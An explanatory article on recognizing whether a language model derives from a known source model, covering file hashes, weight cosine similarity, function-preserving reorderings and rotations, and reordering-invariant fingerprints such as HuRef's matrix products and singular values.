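# Recognizing a known AI model after fine-tuning, pruning, merging or quantization

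## What it means to recognize a modified model

Model fingerprinting is a way to tell whether one AI model descends from another by comparing traits that both already have. A large language model consists of an architecture, which sets what calculations happen in what order, and weights, the billions of learned numbers used in those calculations. Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them can train them further, shrink them or blend them with another model's, then publish the result under a new name. The new model will keep most of the original's abilities.

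Often nobody records which model a modified model came from. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, as of March 2026 in *TensorDex*, a paper on model storage. Only 25.8% had a label naming the model's family, and even among the most downloaded fifth, more than half had none. Users also copy these labels from other repositories or edit them by hand, so a label may be wrong. By 2025, fine-tuned models made up 99.6% of all models on the site.

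An examiner starts with a known model, called the source model, and a suspect model that may descend from it. If the suspect does descend from the source, it is a derived model. A suspect that its developer trained from separate random starting weights is an unrelated model, even if it shares the source's architecture or training data.

### Why a file hash fails

The obvious first check is to compare the files. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, which condenses a file of almost any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256 is one of the algorithms in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government standard. It pads the file, splits it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in order into a 256-bit running state. The final state is the digest. Finding two different files with the same digest is computationally infeasible, so a match shows that the files are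 identical.

Comparing file hashes can identify many exact copies. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, hashed the model files on Hugging Face and found that 1.18 million of 5.69 million were exact duplicates, often because users had re-uploaded a popular model without changing it.

Changing one weight out of seven billion from 0.0131 to 0.0132 flips about half the bits of the model file's hash digest. The new digest is no closer to the old one than an unrelated model's would be. Hash functions are designed this way to expose tampering. Renaming a matrix also produces a new digest, even if no weights change, because common model files open with a header listing each matrix's name, shape, number format and position.

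Hashing each matrix separately helps a little. Wang and colleagues do this in their storage system to find the matrices that a modification left unchanged, for instance when someone trained only a few layers. But a matrix with a single altered entry still counts as new. When they subtracted the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from those of three fine-tuned descendants, the differences were small and clustered around zero. Such small differences are good evidence that the models are related, but hashes don't preserve that information. The examiner needs a summary that hardly changes when someone modifies the weights but differs for a model trained from scratch.

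### The parts of a transformer

Where to look for such a summary depends on how the weights fit together. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in an embedding matrix. Each row of that matrix is a token's embedding, a list of *d* numbers; *d* is 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an older Meta model that many fingerprinting papers use. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the last step as

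p(next token) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* is the list that comes out of the final layer (the hidden state), *W* and *b* are learned, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

Each layer has two blocks. The first is attention, through which tokens exchange information. The layer multiplies each token's list by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies one token's query with an earlier token's key to score how much the first token should draw on the second. Softmax turns the scores into proportions, and the layer adds up the value lists in those proportions. A fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the sum back to *d* numbers. Papers abbreviate the four matrices as Q, K, V and O. The layer runs several copies of this calculation in parallel, called heads. Most recent models also encode word order with RoPE, which rotates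 the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position.

The second block, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately. It expands the *d* numbers into a larger set of internal units, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to *d* numbers.

Before each block, the model normalizes its numbers to keep them in a steady range. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. After each block, the model adds the block's output to the block's input. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, a fingerprinting method based on weight matrices, write this as *Y* = *X* + *f*(*X*). The running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Every block reads from the stream and adds to it, so anyone who wants to disguise a model by rearranging the stream's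 *d* positions has to make matching changes in every layer.

### What people do to a model's weights

The common modifications differ a good deal in how much of this structure they leave in place.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specialized dataset. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), another fingerprinting paper, uses a typical recipe of three passes over Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so each update changes the weights very little. Continued pretraining does this at a far larger scale, usually on raw text or code and with the original objective of predicting the next token. The model with the most continued pretraining in Zeng and colleagues' tests is Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model that Alibaba made by training Qwen2.5-7B on 5.5 trillion more tokens.

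A low-rank adapter (LoRA) lets a developer fine-tune a model by training far fewer numbers. The developer freezes a weight matrix *W*, trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and adds their product to get *W* + *BA*, up to a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, the setting in *The Shape of Ownership*, the developer trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The developer can fold the product into *W* and publish a full model, or publish the adapter alone. In a random sample of 1,742 repositories, Wang and colleagues found 388 small adapters, which together took up about a thousandth of the storage. An adapter contains none of the source's weights and does nothing until someone adds it to them.

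Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them entry by entry. It generally works only when the models share an ancestor, because otherwise the entries at a given position are unrelated.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32. This changes nearly every stored number, but only by a rounding error. Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that seem to matter least to zero and leaves the matrices the same size; *The Shape of Ownership* removes 20% and 50% of the weights this way. Structured pruning cuts out whole units, heads or layers, so matrices shrink or disappear. Zeng and colleagues' test set includes a 1.3-billion-parameter model cut from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A model pruned this way can't be compared with the original entry by entry until someone works out which rows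 and columns were kept.

Upcycling makes the model bigger. The developer copies each feed-forward block several times, adds a small router that picks which copies process each token, and trains the whole model so that the copies, called experts, become different from one another. The result is called a mixture of experts. Zeng and colleagues examined one such model, Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba built from a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

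In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Unlike the other modifications, this doesn't require copying any weights from the teacher to the student.

### What counts as derived

*SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of the field, defines a suspect model as derived if it "inherits a substantial portion of its learned parameters", and consequently its behavior, from the source. This applies whether the suspect is a straight copy, a stolen one or a heavily reworked one.

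The definition is easy to apply to fine-tuning and quantization, but it sets no threshold for "substantial". An equal merge of two models presumably descends from both. If one parent contributes 5% of a merge, whether the merged model counts as its descendant is a matter of judgment.

Distilled models are harder to classify. A student that starts from random weights inherits no parameters from its teacher, so under this definition the two are unrelated, however closely the student imitates the teacher. Shao and colleagues nevertheless list distillation among the modifications a fingerprint should survive, and their benchmark labels the distilled models as derived. Those students probably began as copies of the source model and then learned from a different teacher. HuRef, which uses only weights, separated them perfectly from unrelated models, which would be very unlikely if they had started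 from random weights. The label "distilled" therefore doesn't settle whether a model is descended from another, because that depends on whose weights the student started with.

Given the definition, Shao and colleagues reduce every fingerprinting method to two functions:

- Extract(*M*ₒ) → *F*ₒ takes the source model *M*ₒ and returns its fingerprint *F*ₒ, a compressed record of distinctive traits.
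- Verify(*M*ₛ, *F*ₒ) → 0 or 1 takes the suspect model *M*ₛ and that fingerprint, and returns 1 if the suspect shows a sufficiently similar one.

In practice, Verify usually means computing the same kind of summary for the suspect model, scoring how similar the two summaries are, and comparing the score with a threshold. The summary can be much smaller than the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) records how a model's hidden state changes from layer to layer, and the resulting fingerprints take up less than 0.3 MiB, compared with roughly 14 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight.

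Shao and colleagues also name two properties that a fingerprint must combine. Robustness means that derived models still score high after modification. Uniqueness means that unrelated models score low, even when they have the same architecture. Achieving both is difficult, though either is easy alone. A method that labels every model "derived" is perfectly robust, and a file hash is almost perfectly unique. The scheme does not cover how an examiner comes to suspect a particular model. Shao and colleagues leave that to outward hints such as a matching parameter count or suspiciously similar performance.

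### Fingerprints and planted marks

A developer can also plant a mark in a model before release. The best-known kind is a backdoor trigger. The developer trains the model to give a fixed, odd response to a secret prompt, and later tries the prompt on suspect models. Other schemes write a signal directly into the weights.

The terminology is inconsistent. Shao and colleagues call all planted marks watermarks and reserve "fingerprint" for traits the model has without anyone adding them. Xu and colleagues call both fingerprints, the planted ones "invasive" and the others "intrinsic". Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use the word for secret prompts bound cryptographically to their responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, found the same trigger mechanism called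 "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), which traces descent among models, limits the word to passive signatures in the weights. From here on, "fingerprint" likewise means only a trait that nobody planted.

Planted marks have an advantage over fingerprints as evidence because they are put there deliberately and only the owner holds the key. A fingerprint match is a degree of similarity and, as Liu and colleagues point out, supports only a probabilistic conclusion. However, planting a mark takes extra training and may reduce the model's performance. The decisive limit is that a developer cannot add a mark to copies that other people have already downloaded, which are usually the ones in dispute. Fingerprints work on those copies because extraction needs only the source model as it stands.

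### Weight access and query access

The traits an examiner can extract depend on how much access the suspect model's owner has given. With weight access (also called white-box access), the examiner has the model's files and can run it. Shao and colleagues sort white-box methods by where the traits come from. Static methods read the stored weights without running the model. Forward-pass methods give both models the same inputs, called the probe set, and compare their activations, the internal values computed during the run. Backward-pass methods compare gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight in a training step. As of late 2025, Shao and colleagues knew of only one backward-pass method for language models.

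With query (black-box) access, the examiner can only send inputs and look at outputs, like any customer of a commercial service. Untargeted methods send ordinary questions and compare the style or statistics of the answers. Targeted methods first search for a strange prompt that makes the source model produce one particular response, then try it on the suspect. The prompt resembles a backdoor trigger, except that the examiner discovers it in an unmodified model. The search usually needs the source's weights, but the examiner normally owns the source or can download it. Liu and colleagues add a middle level, grey-box access, where the examiner can see limited internal information.

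Query access lets an examiner test many more suspects, including a stolen model running behind a company's interface, but it gives much weaker evidence. In Shao and colleagues' benchmark, no query-based method came near the better weight-based ones. One reason is that a service's operator can change the answers without changing the weights, by adding a hidden system prompt, using a different randomness setting, or feeding retrieved text from a database into the conversation. These changes don't affect an examiner who has the model's files.

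### Measuring whether a method works

Researchers test a method by scoring pairs of models whose history they know, some derived and some unrelated. Suppose four derived pairs score 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.45, and five unrelated pairs score 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

The true positive rate is the share of derived pairs that the method reports as derived, and the false positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it reports as derived. Both depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.60, the method reports three of the four derived pairs and no unrelated pairs, so the true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 0%. At 0.42, it reports all four derived pairs but also one of the five unrelated pairs, which scored 0.50, so the true positive rate rises to 100% and the false positive rate to 20%.

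AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen derived pair scores above a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 possible comparisons, and the derived pair scores higher in all but one (0.45 against 0.50), so the AUC is 19/20 = 0.95.

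A high AUC can mislead because it averages over thresholds that no careful examiner would use. When a false positive means a false accusation of theft, a method needs to catch derived models while rarely flagging unrelated ones. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate measures this. It is the share of derived models the method catches when the threshold is set to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs. Some papers also give a partial AUC, which covers only false positive rates below 5%. These measures can rank methods differently from the full AUC. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the query-based method TRAP had a higher AUC than MET (0.712 against 0.654), but at a 1% false positive rate TRAP caught 23% of derived models and MET caught 36%.

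In the toy example, a single false positive gives a rate of 20%, so "at 1%" can only mean "with no false positives", and the answer is 75%. Published tests have the same problem, even with larger samples. Zeng and colleagues use 90 unrelated pairs, so one false positive gives a rate of 1.1%. Even with no false positives on 90 independent pairs, the true rate could be about 3%, and these pairs are not independent because they come from only 20 models.

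The z-score measures how far a pair's score stands out from those of unrelated pairs. It is the pair's score minus the unrelated pairs' average, divided by their standard deviation, the typical spread around that average. The unrelated scores above average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the derived pair at 0.90 has a z-score of 4.2, while the one at 0.45 has 1.1 and looks much like an unrelated pair. Zeng and colleagues have good reason to prefer this to raw similarity, since a method that gives derived pairs 10 and unrelated pairs 0.1 separates them better than one that gives 90 and 40. However, a z-score is not a probability. Converting it into one requires assuming a shape for the distribution of unrelated scores, and a few dozen pairs provide the least evidence about that shape in the far tail, where the scores that prompt accusations fall.

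## Comparing stored weights directly, and why reordering defeats it

### Why descent shows in the weights

Developers who train a model from scratch start from random weights. Two random lists of seven billion numbers, centered on zero, are almost exactly at right angles to each other, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically around 0.00001. Someone who modifies a finished model starts from its weights and usually changes them only slightly. So the simplest test of whether one model descends from another is to measure how far apart their weights are.

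Independently trained models keep very different weights even though they learn from similar text. Zhang and Goldstein (2025) explain why in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. For example, rotating one matrix's output changes nothing if the next matrix rotates it back. Moving between such equivalent sets doesn't change the model's error, so the gradient in those directions is zero and training never pushes the model along them. The model's position in those directions therefore stays roughly where the random start put it. Two models share that position if they began from the same start, and otherwise their positions differ at random.

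The argument is exact only with infinite numerical precision and an optimizer that treats all rotated versions of a model alike. The widely used AdamW, unlike plain gradient descent, fails the second condition because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Zhang and Goldstein still found very strong matches in models that developers had trained with AdamW on trillions of additional tokens.

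They also trained four models of 291 million parameters, using two random seeds and two datasets, one of general web text and one of mathematics. Models with the same seed had clearly matching embedding matrices, even after training on different data. Models with different seeds had no significant match, even after training on the same data, although their attention matrices developed some similar block patterns. The models were small and the training runs short, but the result fits the theory that the starting point survives in the weights. Two developers who happened to use the same code and seed could therefore produce models that look related even though neither copied the other. Zhang and Goldstein count such pairs as related by definition.

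### The angle between two models

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, measured this closeness in the most direct way. (Zeng also led the later work on AWM.) They flattened all of a model's weight matrices and biases into one long vector *V* and compared two models by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which they call PCS:

PCS(*A*, *B*) = (*V*ᴬ · *V*ᴮ) / (|*V*ᴬ| |*V*ᴮ|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the value.

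PCS ranged from 99.58% to 99.98% for ten descendants of Meta's original LLaMA-7B, including chatbots, a medical model, a model that accepts images, and two Chinese models whose developers had enlarged the vocabulary and continued pretraining on 20 gigabytes of text. Four independently trained models of the same size and architecture scored only 0.95% to 1.51%. Those scores are still far above 0.001%, the level for purely random vectors, perhaps because some learned numbers, such as normalization gains, are positive in nearly every model.

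The descendants score so high because the cosine falls very slowly as the weights begin to change. If later training adds a change that is *r* times as long as the original weight vector and at right angles to it, the cosine is 1/√(1 + *r*²). On that assumption, the 99.98% for Alpaca, a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, corresponds to a change about 2% as long as the original weight vector. The lowest score, 99.58%, corresponds to a change of about 9%.

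Zeng and colleagues concluded that the direction of a model's weights stays stable once pretraining has converged. They then tried to force it to change by repeating Alpaca's fine-tuning with an extra term in the training loss, the absolute value of the cosine between the model's weights and LLaMA's, which pushed the model away from LLaMA's direction. The ordinary Alpaca averaged 62.5 on eight standard benchmarks. The average fell to 40.3 when the cosine was down to 97.1%, and to 33.4, close to guessing, when it was 87.2%. They took this as evidence that a model can hardly keep its abilities without keeping its direction.

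Random noise has a similar effect. Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the weights to the embedding matrices of two models. The cosine fell to 0.707, as the formula predicts for *r* = 1, and both models dropped to near chance on a broad multiple-choice exam.

But these experiments show only that two crude ways of changing direction are destructive. A short fine-tuning run is too brief for a model to relearn much of what the penalty destroys. With enough data, a model's weights can move much further. Code Llama, a capable programming model that Meta made by training Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens, has a cosine of only 0.53 with Llama 2 in tests by Tang and colleagues. Anyone can also lower the cosine without training, as the swap below shows.

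PCS also has practical drawbacks. The examiner needs both full sets of weights, in matching shapes and a comparable number format, and the fingerprint is as large as the model. In the AWM tests, Zeng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.860 for PCS, and it identified 43% of the derived models at a 1% false positive rate.

### One standard deviation per layer

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, went to the other extreme and kept almost nothing. They reduce each attention matrix to a single number, the standard deviation of its entries. They avoid the feed-forward matrices because upcycling can alter them directly, and the biases and normalization gains because these are easy to manipulate. The procedure has four steps:

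1. In each layer, compute the standard deviation of all the entries in Q, and do the same for K, V and O. A model with 32 layers yields four sequences of 32 numbers.
2. Normalize each sequence by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation.
3. If the two models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter sequences to the length of the longer ones by linear interpolation.
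4. Correlate each sequence with its counterpart in the other model. High correlations for several of the four matrix types suggest descent.

The first step reduces a matrix's millions of entries to one number, their standard deviation, which doesn't depend on where each entry sits. Shuffling the matrix's rows and columns therefore leaves it exactly unchanged. Flipping signs or rotating the matrix barely alters it, because the weights average close to zero and their standard deviation is nearly the same as their root mean square, which these operations preserve. The second step removes the overall size of the weights, leaving only the shape of four curves that show where in the model the attention weights are relatively large or small.

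Unrelated models can have similar curves because architecture and training recipe also affect the curves' shape. Across twelve models, Yoon and colleagues found that most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7, while those within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. A derived model can't score above 1, so its score can't be much higher than a close sibling's. *Who Built This Model?* also found that scores for separately trained models from one series overlapped with those for models from different developers. That overlap matters little for testing only whether one model was made from another, but high scores for siblings increase the risk of a false accusation.

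Test results for the method depend heavily on the models chosen. On the benchmark of Shao and colleagues, Zhang and Goldstein report an AUC of 0.995, with 99% of derived models caught at a 1% false positive rate. On the AWM test set, which includes more drastic modifications such as pruning, Zeng and colleagues report corresponding figures of 0.957 and 75%. The method's average score for derived pairs on that set was only 1.4 standard deviations from its average for unrelated pairs, compared with 57 for PCS. PCS still did worse overall because it completely missed a group of derived models, which its average doesn't reflect.

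### Swapping two units

The cosine compares each weight with whatever sits at the same position in the other model. Those positions are largely arbitrary, as a tiny feed-forward network shows. It takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and has two hidden units. The first has input weights (3, 0) and output weight 2, and the second has input weights (0, 1) and output weight 5. With a nonlinear function φ, the output is

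*y* = 2φ(3*x*₁) + 5φ(*x*₂)

If the units are swapped, and each one's output weight moves along with its input weights, the network computes 5φ(*x*₂) + 2φ(3*x*₁). This is the same sum in a different order, so the output is the same for every input. For example, if φ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, the inputs (1, 2) give 16 both before and after the swap.

The flattened input weights, however, have changed from (3, 0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 3, 0). Every nonzero entry now lines up with a zero, so the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0, whereas identical vectors would give 1. The standard deviation hasn't changed, since the four numbers are the same. Including the output weights raises the cosine to 20/39, or about 0.51, but only because both output weights are positive. In a real model, where positive and negative weights roughly balance, the cosine between a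 matrix and its shuffled version is near zero.

The hidden units in a block of 10,000 can be ordered in 10,000! ways, a number with more than 35,000 digits, so an examiner can't undo a shuffle by trying every order.

### Changes that leave the outputs alone

Reordering is one kind of function-preserving change, which alters the weights but not the model's outputs. In every kind, one matrix introduces a change and a later one cancels it. In the table, each token's list of numbers is a row *x* that matrices multiply from the right. *P* is a permutation matrix, which reorders entries, and *D* is a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s, which flips signs. *c* is a positive number and *C* is any invertible matrix.

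| What changes | New weights | Why the outputs stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the feed-forward units | *W*₁*P* and *P*⁻¹*W*₂ | The nonlinear function treats each unit separately, so *P* passes through it and meets *P*⁻¹ |
| Order, signs and scale of the residual stream | Embeddings *E* become *cEPD*; matrices that write to the stream become *cWPD*; matrices that read from it become *c*⁻¹(*PD*)⁻¹*W* | Every block undoes the change when it reads and reapplies it when it writes |
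| Queries and keys | *QC* and *K*(*C*⁻¹)ᵀ | Attention scores depend on *QK*ᵀ, in which *C* cancels |
| Values and attention outputs | *VC* and *C*⁻¹*O* | The block's output depends on *VO*, in which *C* cancels |

The changes to queries, keys, values and outputs apply within each attention head and can differ from layer to layer, but the change to the residual stream must be the same throughout the model. Someone can also reorder whole heads, as long as matching queries, keys and values stay together.

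RoPE, which encodes word order, restricts the changes that can be made to queries and keys. It rotates the entries of each query and key in pairs, which puts a rotation between *Q* and *K*ᵀ and separates *C* from its inverse. The two cancel only if applying *C* before or after the rotation gives the same result. In the AWM analysis, Zeng and colleagues show that further rotations of the same pairs meet this condition, because two rotations of a plane give the same result in either order. For a head with 128 entries, that leaves 64 angles to choose, along with rescaling, whereas an arbitrary *C* would have 16,384 free numbers. Some newer models also normalize their queries and keys, and for those Zhang and Goldstein allow only sign flips. RoPE doesn't act on the values, so it doesn't limit changes to V and O.

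Normalization limits how the residual stream can be changed without altering the model's output. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries, which doesn't depend on their order or signs and grows in proportion to their scale. Someone can therefore reorder the entries, flip their signs or multiply them all by a factor *c*, provided they reorder and rescale the learned gains to match and multiply by *c*² the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A transformation that stretches some directions more than others fails because it changes the root mean square in a way that depends on the input.

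A general rotation *R* of the stream is a harder case. It preserves the root mean square but mixes entries that the gains then multiply by different amounts. The rotation can pass through only if *R*ᵀ*GR* is diagonal, where *G* is the diagonal matrix of gains. Zeng and colleagues conclude that rotations generally fail unless they only permute entries and flip signs.

That conclusion holds only if the gains stay where they are. The quantization method in *QuaRot* (2024) first multiplies the gains into the matrices that follow. Every gain is then 1, so *G* and *R*ᵀ*R* are both the identity matrix, and the weights can be rotated by any *R* without changing the model's output. For a stream of 4,096 numbers, this gives someone disguising a model about 8.4 million free parameters. They could then restore uneven gains by dividing the next matrices by the same amounts. QuaRot uses rotation to remove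 the extreme values that make 4-bit storage difficult, so rotation alone is not a sign of concealment.

Older models often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of each list. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, which an arbitrary rotation would move. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that this protection can also be removed, by moving the mean subtraction into the neighboring matrices and so rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm. The model can then be rotated like any other.

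The list is incomplete. Zeng and colleagues claimed in 2023 that HuRef covered every change that preserves both architecture and output, but they left out sign flips and rotations of the residual stream. Zhang and Goldstein warn that the full set of such changes is astronomically large and includes some that preserve the output only for particular weight values.

Some of these changes also defeat the standard-deviation fingerprint. Yoon and colleagues describe it as robust to rescaling and linear projection, but their normalization step removes only a factor that all layers share. Doubling Q and halving K in every other layer of an ordinary RoPE model preserves its attention scores but adds a zigzag to the Q and K curves. Someone can also distort the value and output curves by multiplying the value weights by any invertible matrix and the output weights by its inverse, which leaves the model's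 output unchanged.

### How far the cosine falls

Tang and colleagues measured how much reordering degrades PCS in two real models, without retraining them. They shuffled the feed-forward units, the attention dimensions and the residual stream separately, then all three together, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Reordered part | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | 0.37 | 0.59 |
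| Attention dimensions | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Residual stream | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| All three | 0.04 | 0.09 |

An unmodified copy would have a cosine of 1. When only some of the matrices are reordered, the cosine falls by roughly their share of the model's sum of squared weights. The feed-forward matrices therefore account for about 63% of that sum in Llama-3.1-8B. Reordering the residual stream leaves Qwen2.5-7B with a cosine of 0.47, probably because it doesn't move the large bias terms on the queries, keys and values. Reordering the attention dimensions as well removes most of the remaining similarity.

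In the same paper, unrelated models had an average PCS of 0.034. A fully reordered copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.04, which makes it practically indistinguishable by PCS from a model trained from scratch, even though it gives the same answers as the original. Tang and colleagues found that fingerprints designed not to depend on order, including HuRef's matrix products, stayed above 0.99 on the same copies.

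Such disguises seem to be rare. Zhang and Goldstein report that in almost all real cases, including every model in Shao and colleagues' benchmark, nobody had rearranged the insides of the attention blocks. So the cosine is still worth computing first when two models have the same shape. A value near 1 is very strong evidence that they share starting weights, but one model may still descend from the other even if the value is near 0.

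## Fingerprints that reordering cannot change

An examiner can handle reordering by comparing invariants, which are quantities that reordering cannot change. The simplest invariants are products of two matrices that anyone disguising the model must change in opposite ways, so the changes cancel when the matrices are multiplied.

Take the two-unit network above. Multiply each unit's input weights by its output weight and add the results:

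2 × (3, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (6, 5)

Swapping the units swaps the two terms of the sum, so the total is still (6, 5). Rescaling a unit doesn't change the total either. Suppose someone doubles the first unit's input weights to (6, 0) and halves its output weight to 1. If φ replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling its input doubles its output, and the halved output weight cancels this, so the network gives the same answers. The sum is now 1 × (6, 0) + 5 × (0, 1), which is again (6, 5).

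In matrix form, the sum is the product *W*₁*W*₂ of the feed-forward input and output matrices. The product leaves out φ, so different networks can share it. For example, a network with one unit, whose input weights are (6, 5) and output weight is 1, has the same product but computes a different function. In a real model, though, the product has millions of entries, and two unrelated models will not match on all of them by accident.

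### HuRef's three products

The product *W*₁*W*₂ cancels any reordering of the units inside the block, but not a reordering of the residual stream, which shuffles the product's rows and columns. Zeng and colleagues deal with this in HuRef by multiplying on both sides by token embeddings, which have to follow the stream's new order too. If *X* is a matrix whose rows are the embeddings of a fixed set of tokens, HuRef's three invariant terms for a layer are:

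- *M*₁ = *X Q K*ᵀ *X*ᵀ
- *M*₂ = *X V O X*ᵀ
- *M*₃ = *X W*₁ *W*₂ *X*ᵀ

Each entry corresponds to a pair of tokens. In *M*₁, the entry is roughly the attention score the pair would get if the layer received the tokens' raw embeddings, ignoring normalization and word order.

Now suppose someone applies every reordering at once. *P* reorders the residual stream, *S* reorders the feed-forward units, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the invertible changes inside attention. *X* becomes *XP*, *Q* becomes *P*⁻¹*QC*₁, and *K* becomes *P*⁻¹*K*(*C*₁⁻¹)ᵀ. The first term is then:

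*M*₁′ = (*XP*)(*P*⁻¹*QC*₁)(*P*⁻¹*K*(*C*₁⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ(*XP*)ᵀ

= *X* (*PP*⁻¹) *Q* (*C*₁*C*₁⁻¹) *K*ᵀ (*PP*⁻¹)ᵀ *X*ᵀ

= *X Q K*ᵀ *X*ᵀ

For the second term, *V* becomes *P*⁻¹*VC*₂ and *O* becomes *C*₂⁻¹*OP*:

*M*₂′ = (*XP*)(*P*⁻¹*VC*₂)(*C*₂⁻¹*OP*)(*XP*)ᵀ

= *X* (*PP*⁻¹) *V* (*C*₂*C*₂⁻¹) *O* (*PP*ᵀ) *X*ᵀ

= *X V O X*ᵀ

The last step uses *PP*ᵀ = *I*, which holds because the transpose of a permutation matrix undoes the permutation. The third term works the same way, with *W*₁ becoming *P*⁻¹*W*₁*S* and *W*₂ becoming *S*⁻¹*W*₂*P*:

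*M*₃′ = (*XP*)(*P*⁻¹*W*₁*S*)(*S*⁻¹*W*₂*P*)(*XP*)ᵀ

= *X* (*PP*⁻¹) *W*₁ (*SS*⁻¹) *W*₂ (*PP*ᵀ) *X*ᵀ

= *X W*₁ *W*₂ *X*ᵀ

Sign flips of the stream also satisfy *PP*ᵀ = *I*, so they cancel. Multiplying the whole stream by *c* leaves *M*₁ unchanged and multiplies the other two terms by *c*², which does not affect cosine similarity.

Zeng and colleagues score two models by the cosine between their terms, which they call ICS. Eight of the ten LLaMA-7B descendants scored at least 99.2%, and the other two, Chinese models with enlarged vocabularies, scored 93.6% and 91.4%. The four unrelated models scored at most 3.2%. The descendants' scores are slightly lower than with PCS, probably because each term multiplies several altered matrices and their changes add up. Much heavier training lowers ICS considerably more. Reordering should not lower it, though Tang and colleagues point out that 16-bit rounding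 can cause small deviations.

### Choosing the tokens and drawing the dog

To choose the tokens, Zeng and colleagues run a large standard collection of text through the model's tokenizer and count how often each token appears. They drop the tokens that never appear and keep the 4,096 rarest of the rest. Dropping the unseen tokens removes those that a later developer added, for instance to support another language. Rare tokens are useful because later training seldom updates their embeddings. Using a fixed number of tokens makes every term a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, whatever the width of the model. The full fingerprint holds three of these matrices for each layer the examiner selects.

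HuRef can also turn these matrices into a picture of a dog. Zeng and colleagues wanted companies to be able to keep their weights private and still publish something outsiders could compare. A small neural network compresses the terms into a list of numbers that look like draws from a normal distribution, and an image generator, StyleGAN2, turns the list into the picture. Similar terms produce similar dogs. The compressing network trains only on random matrices, learning to give similar outputs for a matrix and a noisy copy of it and different outputs for independent matrices. Anyone can therefore train a new one if they suspect a company of adjusting its model to manipulate the old one's output. However, the picture adds no evidence beyond the terms themselves, and outsiders still have to trust the company to compute it from the right model.

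The tokens are also a weak point if the accuser chooses them. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) searched for tokens that would make two unrelated models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, look alike. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes random substitutions in a set of candidate inputs, keeps the inputs that give the highest similarity, recombines them and repeats. After 100 rounds, the similarity between the two compressed lists had risen from 28% to 95%, and the pictures looked alike too, although neither model had changed. An auditor can prevent this by committing to the text collection and the selection rule before anyone sees a score.

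### What singular values measure

Spectral fingerprints do without tokens altogether. Any matrix acts on its input in three steps: it rotates the input, stretches it by different amounts along perpendicular directions, and rotates the result (either rotation may include a reflection). The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values, and the sorted list of them is its spectrum. In symbols,

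*M* = *U* Σ *Z*ᵀ

where *U* and *Z* are rotations and Σ is a diagonal matrix holding the singular values. If someone rotates the matrix on both sides, by *F* and *H*, the result is *FMH* = (*FU*) Σ (*Z*ᵀ*H*). The outer rotations have changed but Σ has not. Reordering and sign flips count as rotations here, so they leave the spectrum alone too.

The input weights of the two-unit network form a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal. This matrix stretches a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 1, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping the units does not change them, but doubling the first unit's input weights changes them to 6 and 1. The singular values of a single matrix therefore survive reordering but not rescaling. The product (6, 5) has one singular value, √61, or about 7.8, which neither reordering nor rescaling changes.

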